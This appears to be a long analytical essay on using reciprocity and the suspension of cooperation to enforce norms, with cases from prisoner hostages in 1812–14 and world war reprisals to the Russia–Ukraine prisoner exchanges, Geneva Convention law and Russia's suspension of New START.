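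The dispute over the 23 soldiers eased when better evidence arrived. On 18 March 1814 Beasley reported that British officials had assured him they were treating the men like any other prisoners, and that he had confirmed this himself. The agreements that followed are in *Message from the President of the United States*, which President James Madison sent to the House of Representatives that October. On 15 April negotiators agreed to exchange the prisoners taken by Prevost's forces and those taken from them, including most of the hostages but not the original 23 British hostages or the 46 Americans held in response. Monroe dropped this exception in June, citing Beasley's report and the long delay in bringing the soldiers to trial. On 16 July the two sides agreed to release the remaining 69 hostages at once, though each kept the right to take new ones.

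Twenty-one months after the battle, Britain still claimed that emigrants remained its subjects, but it had not tried the men, and the United States had obtained ordinary treatment for them. Fear of retaliation was probably one reason. Monroe thought that it had often stopped European governments from punishing their own subjects captured in foreign service, although he had an obvious interest in saying so.

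Outdated information nearly restarted the dispute. On 9 August Thomas Barclay, the British agent for prisoners in the United States, named eight British prisoners who he believed were still hostages and threatened to confine twice as many Americans in retaliation. Mason replied that he had ordered an end to the special confinement of seven of them in June and of the eighth in July, after a delay caused by the man's attempt to escape.

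The two governments mainly held hostages against each other, each threatening to do to its captives whatever the other did to the captives it held. They kept the hostages out of exchanges but continued to exchange other prisoners. Each accused the other of breaking their exchange agreement, but neither abandoned it.

### Submarine crews in 1915

In February 1915 Germany declared the waters around Britain a war zone in which its submarines would sink merchant ships. The British Admiralty, under Winston Churchill, responded by denying captured submarine crews ordinary prisoner-of-war treatment and confining them separately in naval barracks. In April Germany moved 39 British officers, one for each submariner held this way, from their camps to military prisons, picking several from well-known families.

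Britain gave way in June, soon after Arthur Balfour replaced Churchill at the Admiralty. It put the submariners back among the other prisoners, and Germany returned the officers to ordinary camps. Both sides had good information because Britain had announced its policy and diplomats from the still-neutral United States could visit the men.

Britain and Germany were each trying to change the other's conduct, but Britain was demanding much more. It was punishing a few dozen sailors for a campaign that Germany considered important to winning the war, and the campaign went on. Germany asked only that Britain stop the punishment, which brought Britain almost no military benefit. In terms of the earlier model, the violation was worth so little to Britain that even modest pressure could outweigh it.

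### Shackling and the Free Poles

During the Allied raid on the French port of Dieppe in August 1942, Canadian troops tied the hands of some German prisoners. According to Morrow, Germany responded by binding Commonwealth prisoners, and Britain retaliated against Germans in its custody, although the 1929 Geneva Convention forbade reprisals against prisoners. Britain and Canada removed the shackles in December 1942, but Germany did not until November 1943.

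Matching the German measure had achieved nothing, and Germany did not respond quickly when Britain stopped. Both sides could see what was happening, so poor evidence cannot explain the length of the dispute. Germany also held more British prisoners than Britain held Germans. The side with more captives can always mistreat more men, so Britain had little to gain by continuing.

A British warning about Polish prisoners was more successful. Germany treated the Polish soldiers it had captured in 1939 badly. Other Poles escaped to the West and later fought in units attached to the British army. The British government told Germany to treat these Free Polish soldiers as Commonwealth troops, and Germany complied. It put those it captured in the same camps as British and French prisoners, where they received the same Red Cross parcels and could be elected to leadership positions. Germany kept them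 apart from the Poles captured in 1939, even though the Red Cross pressed it to put the two groups together.

Morrow concludes that the possibility of reciprocal punishment overrode Nazi racial ideology. The comparison is unusually good evidence for this because both groups of prisoners had the same nationality and the same captor. The main difference was that the Free Poles had the backing of a government that held German prisoners. However, the warning protected only the Free Poles, and those captured in 1939 remained outside the bargain, much as former slaves did in the American Civil War.

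### Japan and Tule Lake

Japan's reported refusal to continue civilian exchanges with the United States fits reciprocal suspension better. The two countries exchanged civilians by ship in 1942 and 1943. In November 1943, after unrest at Tule Lake, a California camp where the government confined Japanese Americans it considered disloyal, the US Army took control of the camp. Japan reportedly refused further exchanges because of conditions there.

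If Japan really suspended exchanges because of how people in American hands were treated, it withheld a practice that both sides valued in order to improve that treatment. Spanish diplomats represented Japan's interests and could visit the camp, so Japan had some independent information. But no third exchange took place, and there were other obstacles, including disagreements over who should be sent home. A government that no longer wants an exchange can easily use a complaint about treatment as an excuse. Since the suspension did not lead to compliance and a return to exchange, the case shows at most that a state might try this approach.

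The table sets out the five disputes.

| Dispute | Norm at issue | What a side withheld, inflicted or threatened | What each side could see | Who gave way | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queenston captives, 1812–14 | Treat naturalised Americans as prisoners of war, not traitors | Hostages held in close confinement and kept out of exchange | Agents could write and visit, but news was slow and sometimes wrong | Both in part, after 21 months | Reprisal in kind, with a partial suspension |
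| Submarine crews, 1915 | Treat submariners as ordinary prisoners | Germany put 39 British officers in prison | Public policies and visits by neutral diplomats | Britain, about two months after Germany's response | Reprisal in kind |
| Free Polish soldiers, 1940–45 | Treat them as Commonwealth troops | Britain gave a warning that implied retaliation | Red Cross contact with the camps | Germany, which complied from the start | Threat of reprisal |
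| Shackling, 1942–43 | Do not bind prisoners | Each side bound the other's men | Both sides acted openly | Britain and Canada after two months, Germany after thirteen | Reprisal in kind |
| Tule Lake, from 1943 | Improve conditions for Japanese internees | Japan reportedly refused further civilian exchanges | Visits by Spanish diplomats | Neither, as far as exchange was concerned | Possible true suspension |

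The successful reprisals are not straightforward evidence for suspension, because a prisoner in a punishment cell suffers at once and his government knows why, while an army that can no longer exchange prisoners may not feel the loss for months. The Confederacy, for example, did not feel it at first in 1863. But these disputes do support the argument about the size of the demand, since each government could make its concession and carry on the war much as before.

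### What statistics show about compliance

*Order within Anarchy* (Morrow 2014) studies compliance with the laws of war systematically, which is useful because a few famous disputes may give a misleading picture. According to Chilton's review of the book, *Gaming the Laws of War*, the data cover wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1899 to the Gulf War of 1991. Morrow divides each war into pairs of enemies, such as the United States and Japan in the Second World War, and scores how well each side complied with the law on nine issues, including prisoners, civilians, and chemical and biological weapons.

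States were more likely to restrain themselves when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty. But if one of these states then violated the treaty, the other was also more likely to respond with violations of its own. Morrow attributes both results to the common standard that a treaty sets before a war.

Compliance was also weaker on issues where individual soldiers had more opportunity to break the rules, such as the treatment of enemies trying to surrender. A government can keep poison gas locked away until it decides to use it, but it can't supervise every soldier who takes a prisoner. Threats against a government work less well when it has little control over the conduct in question. Violations also tended to come early in a war, before either side had much chance to learn how the other would respond.

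Death rates in captivity are a cruder measure of how armies treated prisoners, but they are easier to compare. Morrow collected them for the Second World War in an earlier article.

| Prisoners | Captor | Share who died |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | Germany | about 60% |
| German | Soviet Union | 15–33% |
| American and Commonwealth | Japan | 27% |
| Japanese | Soviet Union | 10% |
| American and Commonwealth | Germany | 4% |
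| German | United States and Commonwealth | under 1% |
| Japanese | United States | relatively low, mainly suicides |

Soviet soldiers in German prisons were about fifteen times as likely to die as American and Commonwealth soldiers. Chilton cites slightly different figures from Morrow's book: 57 percent of Soviet prisoners, more than three million men, died, compared with 4 percent of western prisoners. Germany and the western powers had ratified the 1929 convention on prisoners, but the Soviet Union had not.

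The treaty does not explain the whole difference. Nazi leaders regarded Slavs as racially inferior, and they would probably have treated Soviet prisoners far worse than British ones even if the Soviet Union had ratified. States that intend to treat prisoners well are also more likely to ratify. Morrow accepts this and sees it as part of how the treaties work, because other governments can use ratification to judge which states are likely to comply. But persuading a reluctant state to sign might therefore not improve its conduct much.

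Reciprocity doesn't explain every case in the table either. American forces generally followed the rules in treating the few Japanese soldiers who reached their camps, although Japan was abusing American prisoners. Japan had treated Russian prisoners well in the war of 1904–05 and German prisoners well in the First World War. Morrow says it did so partly to win sympathy among the western powers. By the 1940s its government no longer had that incentive, and it taught its soldiers that surrender was shameful.

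In *Life and Death in Captivity* (2015), the political scientist Geoffrey Wallace looked for other causes of prisoner abuse, using data on wars between states from 1898 to 2003. He found that democracies were less likely to abuse prisoners, and that abuse was more likely in wars of attrition and wars fought to annex territory. These findings suggest that an outside threat will have to be larger in a long war of attrition, because a captor has more to lose by complying than it would in a short war. It can save food and guards by neglecting its prisoners, or gain labour by overworking them.

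### Why the data cannot test suspension

Neither Morrow's nor Wallace's findings show whether stopping a valued practice improves the treatment of prisoners, because their main measures describe how captors behaved. To test this, a researcher would also need to know which practices the two sides shared, when one side stopped a practice, what it demanded and whether it offered to resume.

Even with that information, a simple comparison could mislead, because governments suspend cooperation when treatment is already bad. In an invented set of 100 captors, 80 treat their prisoners well and never face a suspension, while 20 abuse theirs. Their enemies suspend exchanges with ten of the abusers, and four of those improve. Of the ten abusers who face no suspension, only one improves. Suspension therefore raises an abuser's chance of improvement from 10 to 40 percent. But it would look harmful to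 a researcher who compared all the captors at the end, because only 40 percent of those who faced a suspension would be treating prisoners well, compared with 90 percent of the rest.

Successful threats are also hard to count. During the Second World War, the United States tried German prisoners who had murdered fellow prisoners for disloyalty to the Nazis, but it did not execute them until the war was over. Morrow cites the case as an example of states' caution about such trials when the enemy holds their own men. Germany did not retaliate, so a record of reprisals would miss this caution. Similarly, the data would show that a captor behaved well, but not that it did so because it feared losing an exchange.

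Chilton also finds it hard to follow how Morrow tested each of his hypotheses. He doubts that ratification will reveal as much about governments' intentions in future, because almost every state has now joined the 1949 Geneva Conventions. He also points out that Morrow's study leaves out civil wars, which have become more common than wars between states. The study would therefore have excluded the American Civil War even if its data had begun earlier.

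### Russia and Ukraine: exchange alongside torture

Russia and Ukraine have exchanged prisoners since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. IANS's *Russia and Ukraine Swap 160 Prisoners Each in Latest Exchange* (2026) lists the exchange of 26 June 2026 as the 76th. Few conflicts offer such a clear opportunity to enforce norms by suspending exchanges, because the exchanges are regular, both governments want their people back, and one side's captors have committed grave and repeated abuses.

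The United Nations human rights office has interviewed both Ukrainian and Russian prisoners. More than nine in ten of the released Ukrainian prisoners it spoke to described torture or other ill-treatment, including beatings and electric shocks. The abuse was systematic and often continued throughout their captivity. The office also documented torture and ill-treatment of Russian prisoners, mostly at capture or in transit, which generally ended when they reached official camps. Ukraine allowed UN staff to interview Russians in its camps. Russia did not give them comparable access, so the evidence about its prisons comes largely from people who have left them.

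The largest exchange up to the autumn of 2026 returned 1,000 people to each side over three days in May 2025, after talks in Istanbul. According to the Kyiv Independent's *'Large-scale' prisoner exchange agreed as 2nd day of Abu Dhabi talks concludes* (2026), Ukraine got back 880 military personnel and 120 civilians. The exchanges of 2026 were smaller. The eleventh, on 23 October, returned 270 to each side.

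### Halts without a demand about treatment

The exchanges have stopped several times, but neither government publicly cited torture as a reason. Ukrainian officials blamed Russia for a long halt from August 2023 to January 2024. Another halt began after an exchange in October 2025. Gamereactor's *Russia and Ukraine exchange bodies of fallen soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported that in late January 2026 each government was accusing the other of delaying further releases.

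The two sides kept exchanging the bodies of dead soldiers during the second halt in prisoner exchanges. On 29 January Russia handed over 1,000 bodies that it said were those of Ukrainian soldiers, and Ukraine returned 38 Russian bodies. A government that wanted to apply as much pressure as possible might have stopped both kinds of exchange.

Russia and Ukraine resumed exchanges in February after talks in Abu Dhabi, each returning 157 prisoners, according to the Rio Times' *Russia, Ukraine Agree Large Prisoner Swap* (2026). At talks in Geneva, they then committed to another round of exchanges. They exchanged 200 prisoners each on 5 March and planned to exchange 300 more each the next day, even though they remained deadlocked over territory, as Newsmax's *Ukraine, Russia Exchange 200 POWs Each in Latest Swap* (2026) reported.

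Mediators have helped keep the exchanges separate from the rest of the war. The United Arab Emirates mediated the exchange of 103 prisoners a side on 19 August, when, according to Africanews' *Russia and Ukraine Exchange 103 Prisoners Each in Latest Swap* (2026), the wider peace talks were largely frozen. A mediator can bring both sides back to an exchange after a quarrel. It may also be reluctant to help either side attach new conditions, since that could endanger the next exchange.

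### Why Ukraine has kept exchanging

The best explanation for Ukraine's restraint is that exchanges rescue the same prisoners that a suspension would be meant to protect. A Ukrainian soldier who goes home is no longer at risk of torture in a Russian prison. Suspending exchanges to demand better treatment would keep him there in the hope that Russia would treat him less badly. The Union's choice in 1863 was different because the Confederates would not exchange Black soldiers, so continuing to exchange white ones did nothing to free the Black prisoners.

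The earlier model treated the practice and the norm as separate benefits, but for Ukraine they overlap, because every exchange reduces the number of people at risk. The more prisoners Ukraine expects to recover soon, the less it has to gain from a rule about how Russia treats them in the meantime. The rule would matter more for prisoners who have little chance of being exchanged.

Suspending prisoner exchanges would also deprive Ukraine of much of its evidence, as it did the Union, because released prisoners are the main witnesses to conditions inside Russian prisons. Ukraine could demand visits by neutral inspectors instead, but Russia has good reason to fear what they would find.

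Ukraine also depends on the exchange because it mostly recovers its soldiers one for one and needs Russian prisoners to offer in return. Gamereactor's *Russia and Ukraine complete new prisoner exchange* reported that, after an exchange in August 2025, President Volodymyr Zelensky credited Ukrainian troops with replenishing the country's "exchange fund" by capturing more Russians. The term implies that Ukraine wants to trade its captives for its own people as soon as it can.

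How much Russia values the exchanges is harder to judge. It has agreed to dozens of them, so it must see some benefit in recovering its soldiers or in being seen to negotiate. For a suspension to deter torture, that benefit would have to outweigh whatever the Russian authorities gain from torture, such as confessions, information and intimidation. Ukraine could find out only by stopping the exchanges, and its prisoners would suffer in the meantime.

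These reasons are inferred from Ukraine's position, not from any public statement of why it has not linked the exchanges to torture. They don't show that a threat would fail. A short suspension with a narrow demand, such as Red Cross access to one prison, might do less harm than a general halt, and its results would be easier to judge.

### The dispute over lists in late 2026

On 11 November 2026, after two days of American-mediated talks in Abu Dhabi, Russia and Ukraine announced that they had agreed to another large prisoner exchange. A Russian general expected it within two or three weeks, but Vladimir Medinsky, the head of the Russian delegation, said the agreement was only "in principle", according to KIOS's *Russia and Ukraine agree to a prisoner exchange as talks end* (2026). On 25 November Kyrylo Budanov, Zelensky's chief of staff, said Ukraine hoped to bring home about 1,000 people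 in several stages. He thought the first could return in late November or early December, according to Report's *Ukraine–Russia POW exchange could begin in late November, Budanov says* (2026).

The two sides then argued over whom to include. On 2 December Medinsky claimed that Russia had given Ukraine a list of 1,175 prisoners a week earlier and that Ukraine had accepted only 117 of them. He also accused Ukraine of failing to send its own list. UNN's *The Russian side accused Ukraine of delaying a large-scale exchange of prisoners* (2026) reports these claims and a Ukrainian official's statement of 26 November that Ukraine was working to recover more than 1,500 people and that Russia had approved some of the candidates Ukraine proposed.

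Ukraine's coordination headquarters for prisoners denied causing the delay. It said it had sent its lists in advance and called the Russian claim an information provocation, according to h.ua's *Росія заявила про готовність обміняти 1175 українських військовополонених* (2026). Both governments said they were still ready to carry out the exchange. Outsiders have only these competing statements, so they cannot tell which government was delaying it.

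Who is on the lists matters because the two governments may want to release different people. UA.News' *Ukraine and Russia are coordinating a new large-scale prisoner exchange* reports that Ukraine's human rights commissioner, Dmytro Lubinets, said Ukraine would give priority to women, the seriously ill and those held longest. Medinsky said that Ukraine was mainly interested in members of the Azov regiment, a Ukrainian unit that Russia has banned as a terrorist organisation, according to Sputnik's *Russia Handed Ukraine List of 1,175 Prisoners Week Ago* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and Medinsky had an interest in suggesting that Ukraine was abandoning its other soldiers.

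If Russia refused to release any more Azov prisoners, Ukraine would face a choice closer to the Union's. Further exchanges would bring other soldiers home but leave the Azov prisoners behind, so Ukraine would have a stronger reason to suspend exchanges until Russia included them. Ukraine could also check whether Russia had met that demand by seeing who came home.

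## The objection that captives pay for the suspension

A halt in exchanges would keep Ukrainian soldiers in the prisons where Russia tortures them. Any suspension of a prisoner exchange raises a moral objection of this kind, because captives bear much of the cost. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Suspending an exchange foreseeably keeps people in captivity longer, and some of them die there.
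2. Those people did not commit the violation that the suspender wants to stop.
3. Nobody may make people bear such costs in order to put pressure on someone else.
4. Suspending an exchange is therefore wrong.

### Who bears the cost

Suspending prisoner exchanges affects captives on both sides. The side that suspends them decides how well the enemy soldiers it holds live. If it feeds and houses them properly, they may be safer than they would be back at the front. It has much less control over what happens to its own soldiers in enemy camps.

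Nobody knows how many deaths the halt in prisoner exchanges caused during the American Civil War, but the argument requires only that it caused some deaths the suspender could foresee. Grant foresaw them, since he admitted that refusing to exchange prisoners was hard on the men in Southern prisons.

A halt may also save lives by ending the abuse. Suppose 100 captives die because of the halt, while 300 others survive because the target changes its conduct. Someone who only counts lives would approve, but the objector would still ask what entitles a government to sacrifice the 100.

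It is hard to deny that the captives are innocent of the violation. In *The End of Reciprocity*, a study of what the United States owed al-Qaeda suspects, Osiel explains that the law of war assumes ordinary soldiers are not to blame for their rulers' decisions. He suggests that retaliating against only the leaders of a group that attacks civilians would escape the usual criticism that reprisals punish the innocent. A suspender could try something similar. In May 1863 the Union at first suspended exchanges only for Confederate officers, who were closer to the people making policy. But most of those officers had no say in how the Confederacy treated Black soldiers, and neither did any of the Union officers who stayed in Southern prisons as a result.

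### Using people and failing to help them

The premise about pressure is easier to dispute. A halt works because the target wants its soldiers back, so the suspender is using those soldiers' continued captivity as a means. The suffering of the suspender's own soldiers puts no pressure on the target and, if anything, pushes the suspender to give in. That suffering is a side effect, and many philosophers think harm that is a foreseen side effect is easier to justify than harm used as a means.

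The objection that a suspension uses people therefore applies mainly to enemy captives, whom the suspending government can keep reasonably safe, though the Union often failed to. A government at war accepts that some of its own soldiers will die whenever it orders an attack. It still needs a goal worth the loss, and it should first ask whether a shorter or narrower suspension would achieve it.

Another reply is that withholding an optional release differs from inflicting harm, since a captor must feed a healthy prisoner but need not send him home early. This reply is much weaker if the camp is deadly, because the captor is then keeping the prisoner in danger that it could reduce. It is also weaker if the two governments have already signed an exchange agreement, because the prisoner then has some claim to the release that the suspension withholds.

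### Leaving one group behind

A prisoner exchange that leaves out one group can abandon that group by using up most of the leverage that might have freed them. Suppose each side holds 1,000 prisoners, and the target will return only 900 because it has enslaved the other 100. If the suspender accepts a man-for-man exchange on those terms, the target gets 900 of its soldiers back and can gain only another 100 by freeing the enslaved prisoners. If the suspender refuses, the target can gain all 1,000 by changing its policy.

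This justifies a halt only if the halt has some chance of success. If the target would never give up the 100, the halt keeps 900 men in prison and helps nobody. That was a serious problem with holding out for former slaves in the autumn of 1864, although Grant could not have been certain that the Confederacy would never yield.

Another reply is that a state owes all its soldiers equal protection, which is the reason Grant gave when he rejected Lee's offer. But equality alone can't justify a halt, because leaving everyone in prison also treats them equally. A better version of the reply is that a government should not sign an agreement that puts the enemy's discrimination into practice. That could justify refusing even when refusal frees nobody. However, the state also owes protection to the prisoners who could have gone home, and they can reasonably ask how long they must wait.

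One way to weigh their claims is to ask what a soldier would accept before he knew which group he would be in. Suppose one captive in ten belongs to the excluded group and faces an extra 30 percent risk of death. A halt would remove that risk but add 5 percentage points to everyone's risk. The soldier's chance of dying would rise by 2 points, because the halt would remove an average risk of 3 points and add 5. He might still choose the halt if he feared enslavement enough, but he probably would not accept one with no limit on its length.

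### When the suspender profits

These replies are less convincing when the side that suspends exchanges gains a military advantage, as the Union did by 1864. The distinction between withholding release and inflicting harm still applies to enemy captives, since a captor may hold soldiers to keep them out of the fighting, but it does not explain why that side's own soldiers must stay in prison.

The replies about abandonment and equal protection fail completely if the suspender would refuse an exchange even after the target agreed to include everyone. The halt then does nothing for the excluded group and treats prisoners equally only by leaving them all in captivity. Grant's remark to Seward that there should be no exchange until the war ended, taken literally, has this result and leaves only his argument that the halt protected the men still fighting. That may have been a good military reason,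 but it would have applied even if the Confederacy had treated every prisoner well. In Grant's answer to Lee that October, however, the deciding issue was the exclusion of former slaves, which leaves some doubt about whether he held to this position.

A government can benefit from a suspension and still intend to end it on the stated terms. Others can't see its intentions, but they can see whether it publishes those terms, exempts the sick and wounded, and accepts full compliance when the target offers it. A government that benefits also has less reason to question a false report of abuse, so it should ask someone with no stake in the suspension to check the evidence.

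### What the law allows a captor to withhold

The Third Geneva Convention (*Geneva Convention Relative to the Treatment of Prisoners of War*, 1949) separates what a captor owes its prisoners from what it may refuse them. Article 13 bans reprisals against prisoners of war. It also treats any unlawful act or omission that kills a prisoner or seriously endangers his health as a serious breach, so a captor may not neglect prisoners to pressure their government either. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) adds that prisoners' treatment must be open to supervision. The convention gives delegates of the ICRC and of protecting powers access to all places where prisoners may be held and lets them interview prisoners without witnesses.

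The table applies these rules to measures that a suspender might consider in a war between states.

| Measure | Is it allowed? |
|---|---|
| Cutting prisoners' food or medical care | No (Articles 13 and 15) |
| Barring visits to the camps | No, except for imperative military necessity |
| Keeping back seriously wounded or sick prisoners | No (Articles 109 and 110) |
| Refusing to agree to an exchange of able-bodied prisoners | Yes (Article 109 makes such agreements optional) |
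| Stopping an exchange that the two sides have already agreed | Doubtful, unless the agreement allows it (Article 6) |
| Keeping prisoners after active hostilities have ended | No, apart from those facing criminal charges or serving sentences (Articles 118 and 119) |

A captor must send seriously wounded and sick prisoners home "regardless of number or rank", so it can't demand a prisoner in exchange for each one. This rule covers prisoners gravely weakened by conditions that are incurable or unlikely to heal within a year, and those who have recovered but with grave and permanent damage. A captor may not send these prisoners home against their will while the war continues.

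Article 109 provides only that governments "may" agree to repatriate able-bodied prisoners who have been held for a long time. A captor has no duty to make such an agreement, so refusing to make one is not a reprisal. But under Article 6, prisoners keep the benefit of special agreements between the warring states unless an agreement expressly provides otherwise or a party gives them something better. On a plain reading, a government that halts an agreed exchange to punish the enemy breaks a duty that protects the prisoners, and the halt could count as a forbidden reprisal.

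A government can reduce this risk by writing a suspension clause into the exchange agreement, or by agreeing to one round at a time and declining the next. Prisoners and their families would then also know in advance that the exchange might stop.

Article 117 forbids governments from using repatriated people for active military service. If governments applied this rule to exchanged prisoners and obeyed it, an exchange would not return soldiers to the front. Grant's military argument would then lose most of its force, and a government that suspended exchanges could more easily show that it was doing so to enforce the norm.

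Most of these rules apply only to wars between states. In civil wars, Article 3 requires both sides to treat captives humanely, without discrimination by race, and forbids murder, torture and hostage-taking, but it does not require them to send wounded prisoners home. It urges them to adopt the convention's other rules by special agreement. A modern government in the Union's position would therefore have fewer fixed duties regarding prisoner exchange, though it could not lawfully threaten to kill captives as Lincoln did.

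### Why the other side's breach does not cancel these duties

A state can't escape its duties to prisoners by suspending the convention that protects them. Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* ordinarily lets a state specially affected by another party's material breach suspend a multilateral treaty between the two of them. But Article 60(5), which Switzerland proposed, excludes provisions that protect the human person in humanitarian treaties, especially bans on reprisals. If an enemy tortures a government's captured soldiers, that government would seem to be specially affected, but it must still treat its own prisoners properly.

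Article 50 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) limits countermeasures in a similar way. It protects human rights, the humanitarian bans on reprisals, and peremptory norms, which are rules that no state may set aside. The exception is therefore not limited to treaties on prisoners.

Neither exception mentions prisoner exchanges. An exchange agreement is arguably a humanitarian treaty because it frees people from captivity, in which case a breach by one side would not entitle the other to suspend it. But the agreement could also be seen as merely arranging a benefit that neither side had to grant. Article 60(4) preserves a treaty's own provisions on breach, which is another reason to include a suspension clause.

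### Whether the law can do without reciprocity

The Red Cross case for unconditional duties goes back to the nineteenth century. In the Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* (2025), the political scientist Bryan Peeler reports that the founders of the ICRC feared the law would lose its moral purpose if protection for prisoners and the wounded depended on the enemy's conduct. After the Second World War, reformers also worried that governments would excuse their own cruelty by saying the other side had started it. Unconditional duties are also useful when evidence is weak, because a false report about the enemy can't release a captor from them.

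In *The Persistence of Reciprocity in International Humanitarian Law*, Peeler thinks that reciprocity has survived anyway. He distinguishes legal reciprocity, which states write into treaties, from strategic reciprocity, which they use to influence an enemy whatever the treaties require. In Vietnam, the United States gave captured Viet Cong fighters prisoner-of-war status although the Viet Cong did not follow the laws of war. Peeler attributes this to concern for Americans in enemy hands. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States denied that status to Taliban and al-Qaeda detainees. Peeler argues that a state is less likely to grant it to fighters from an insurgent group that holds few of the state's soldiers and so can't retaliate much.

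Two decisions by one country are limited evidence, and the wars differed in other ways. Peeler's account also explains what governments do, which leaves open what they should do. If he is right, reciprocity does little to protect prisoners whose side holds few enemy soldiers, and those prisoners most need their captors to have duties that don't depend on it.

In the Lieber Institute's *Reciprocity Without Retaliation* (2026), Peeler argues that the ban on reprisals changed reciprocity without abolishing it, and he does not want to bring reprisals back. He cites the Russia-Ukraine exchanges as an example of the simplest form of reciprocity, in which each side answers restraint with restraint. States may also comply because they expect other governments to respect them for it, even if the enemy offers nothing in return.

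Reciprocity can also work without a government deciding to retaliate. Morrow points out that rumours about the treatment of prisoners spread quickly through armies. Soldiers who expect abuse are less willing to surrender and may keep fighting in a hopeless position, killing more of the abusive captor's troops. A captor therefore has some reason to treat prisoners decently even if the enemy never threatens to retaliate.

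Osiel examines two arguments for making restraint conditional. One is that fairness requires both sides to fight under the same rules, since otherwise the side that breaks them gains an advantage. The other is that nobody can enforce the rules without a right to retaliate. He reports that recent research on past wars found almost no one-sided restraint. The decent American camps for Japanese prisoners in the Second World War were one exception.

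Osiel concludes that reciprocity is firmly embedded in the law but, as people generally understand it, gives the United States no reason to restrain itself against an enemy like al-Qaeda, which will never show restraint in return. He finds better reasons in military honour and in what the United States gains from other countries' confidence in the legal system. He calls this second reason diffuse reciprocity, because the return comes later and from many states. George Washington gave an early example of restraint without an immediate return during the American Revolution. He told the British commander that he would retaliate for the deadly treatment of American prisoners, but then ordered his officers to treat 221 British soldiers captured at Princeton humanely.

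Osiel's reasons for restraint fit a suspension that leaves the captor's basic duties intact. A government can refuse an optional exchange and still feed its prisoners, admit inspectors and send the badly wounded home. But each unconditional legal duty leaves the government with less to withhold. Under the Third Geneva Convention, the release of able-bodied prisoners is the main thing left to bargain with, and many governments want their own soldiers back too badly to suspend exchanges.

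## Arms control and scientific exchange in peacetime

In peacetime, rivals can withhold missile data, scientific meetings or membership in a professional association, which puts fewer lives at risk than halting prisoner exchanges. The United States withheld nuclear data from Russia to bring it back to an arms treaty. American scientists stopped holding joint meetings with the Soviets over the exile of the physicist Andrei Sakharov. The World Psychiatric Association demanded evidence of reform before it would readmit Soviet psychiatrists. The Soviet psychiatrists made the clearest concession, but only after a new Soviet leadership had begun to change policy for its own reasons.

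### What New START let each side check

New START, a treaty that took effect in 2011, limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia. Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year. They exchanged data on their missiles, bombers, warheads and bases twice a year, and between exchanges they notified each other when weapons moved. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an account in the American Journal of International Law, counts 328 inspections and 25,449 notifications up to February 2023.

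The treaty also forbade each side from hiding weapons from the other's satellites, but satellites can't show how many warheads a missile carries, so the two sides needed inspectors to check. According to the US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the hosts at a missile or submarine base declared the number of warheads on every deployed missile. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads.

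They could check at most ten missiles a year in this way. If one missile in ten secretly carried an extra warhead, ten random checks would have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one such missile. If only one in fifty did, the chance would be about 18 percent. The State Department thought that even a modest risk of being caught could discourage false declarations.

The table compares the three limits with the last totals each side had declared by spring 2023. The final column is based on the work of the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, German and Russian arms control experts.

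| What the treaty limited | Limit | Russia, September 2022 | United States, March 2023 | Can satellites check it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and heavy bombers | 700 | 540 | 662 | Probably |
| Warheads on them | 1,550 | 1,549 | 1,419 | With much less confidence |
| Launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 800 | 759 | 800 | Probably |

Russia's last figure for warheads was one below the limit, so even a tiny undeclared increase would have broken it.

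### Russia's suspension and what it demanded

The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia exempted all its sites from inspection, saying American travel and visa restrictions kept its own inspectors out. In November it called off a meeting of the commission that handled disputes under the treaty. In January 2023 the State Department declared Russia in breach for refusing both the inspections and the meeting. On 21 February President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty, and a week later it stopped sending data and notifications.

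The Russian Foreign Ministry justified the suspension by accusing the United States of seeking Russia's "strategic defeat", expanding its missile defences and helping Ukraine to attack bases that the treaty covered. It also complained that the United States had removed more than 100 weapons from the treaty's count, by renaming or converting them, without letting Russia verify the conversions properly. The United States denied breaking the treaty and called the suspension legally invalid. Russia still promised to stay within the treaty's numerical limits and to keep announcing missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

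This was Russia's attempt at reciprocal suspension. The data and inspections had benefited both sides, and the ministry said Russia could reverse its decision if Washington showed "political will" and worked towards general de-escalation. Deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said Russia would not end the suspension until the United States was ready to give up its hostile policy, above all over Ukraine, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* recounts that Putin also wanted France and Britain brought into arms control talks.

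The United States was very unlikely to change its whole policy on Ukraine to get missile data back. The dispute over converted weapons was much smaller, and the two governments might have settled it by arranging a closer look at the weapons. Russia gave up the chance to find out whether that would work when it tied the dispute to the war.

### The American countermeasures

According to Fortune (2023), the United States offered to keep providing its data after Putin's announcement, but Russia said it would not share its own. On 30 March 2023 the United States withheld its data too. From 1 June it also withheld telemetry (the technical data a missile transmits in flight) and notifications about its weapons, and it revoked Russian inspectors' visas.

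The US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) presents these steps as proportionate, reversible and intended to induce Russia to comply. The United States told Russia about them in advance and offered to reverse them. It stayed within the treaty's limits and continued to announce missile launches. This conduct closely follows the law of countermeasures. It also has features of reciprocal suspension, but it is closer to in-kind tit-for-tat because the United States withheld the same kind of cooperation that Russia had stopped.

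Despite the measures, Russia never resumed the inspections or the data exchange before the treaty expired. The Moscow Times (2023) reported that in May 2023 Ryabkov saw no reason to discuss the treaty with the United States at all. On 2 June, after the two governments had talked, an American official said that Moscow "refused to change their current course", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*.

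To see why, suppose that receiving American data is worth 3 units a year to Russia and that sending its own loses it 1 unit in secrecy. A full exchange is then worth 2 to Russia. If Russia stops sending data and the United States doesn't, Russia gets 3. Once the United States stops as well, Russia gets nothing. The American measures therefore stopped Russia from receiving data without sending any, which was one of their stated purposes. But Russia had to expect this response when it stopped sending data, so either the exchange was worth little to it or it hoped to gain something bigger over Ukraine.

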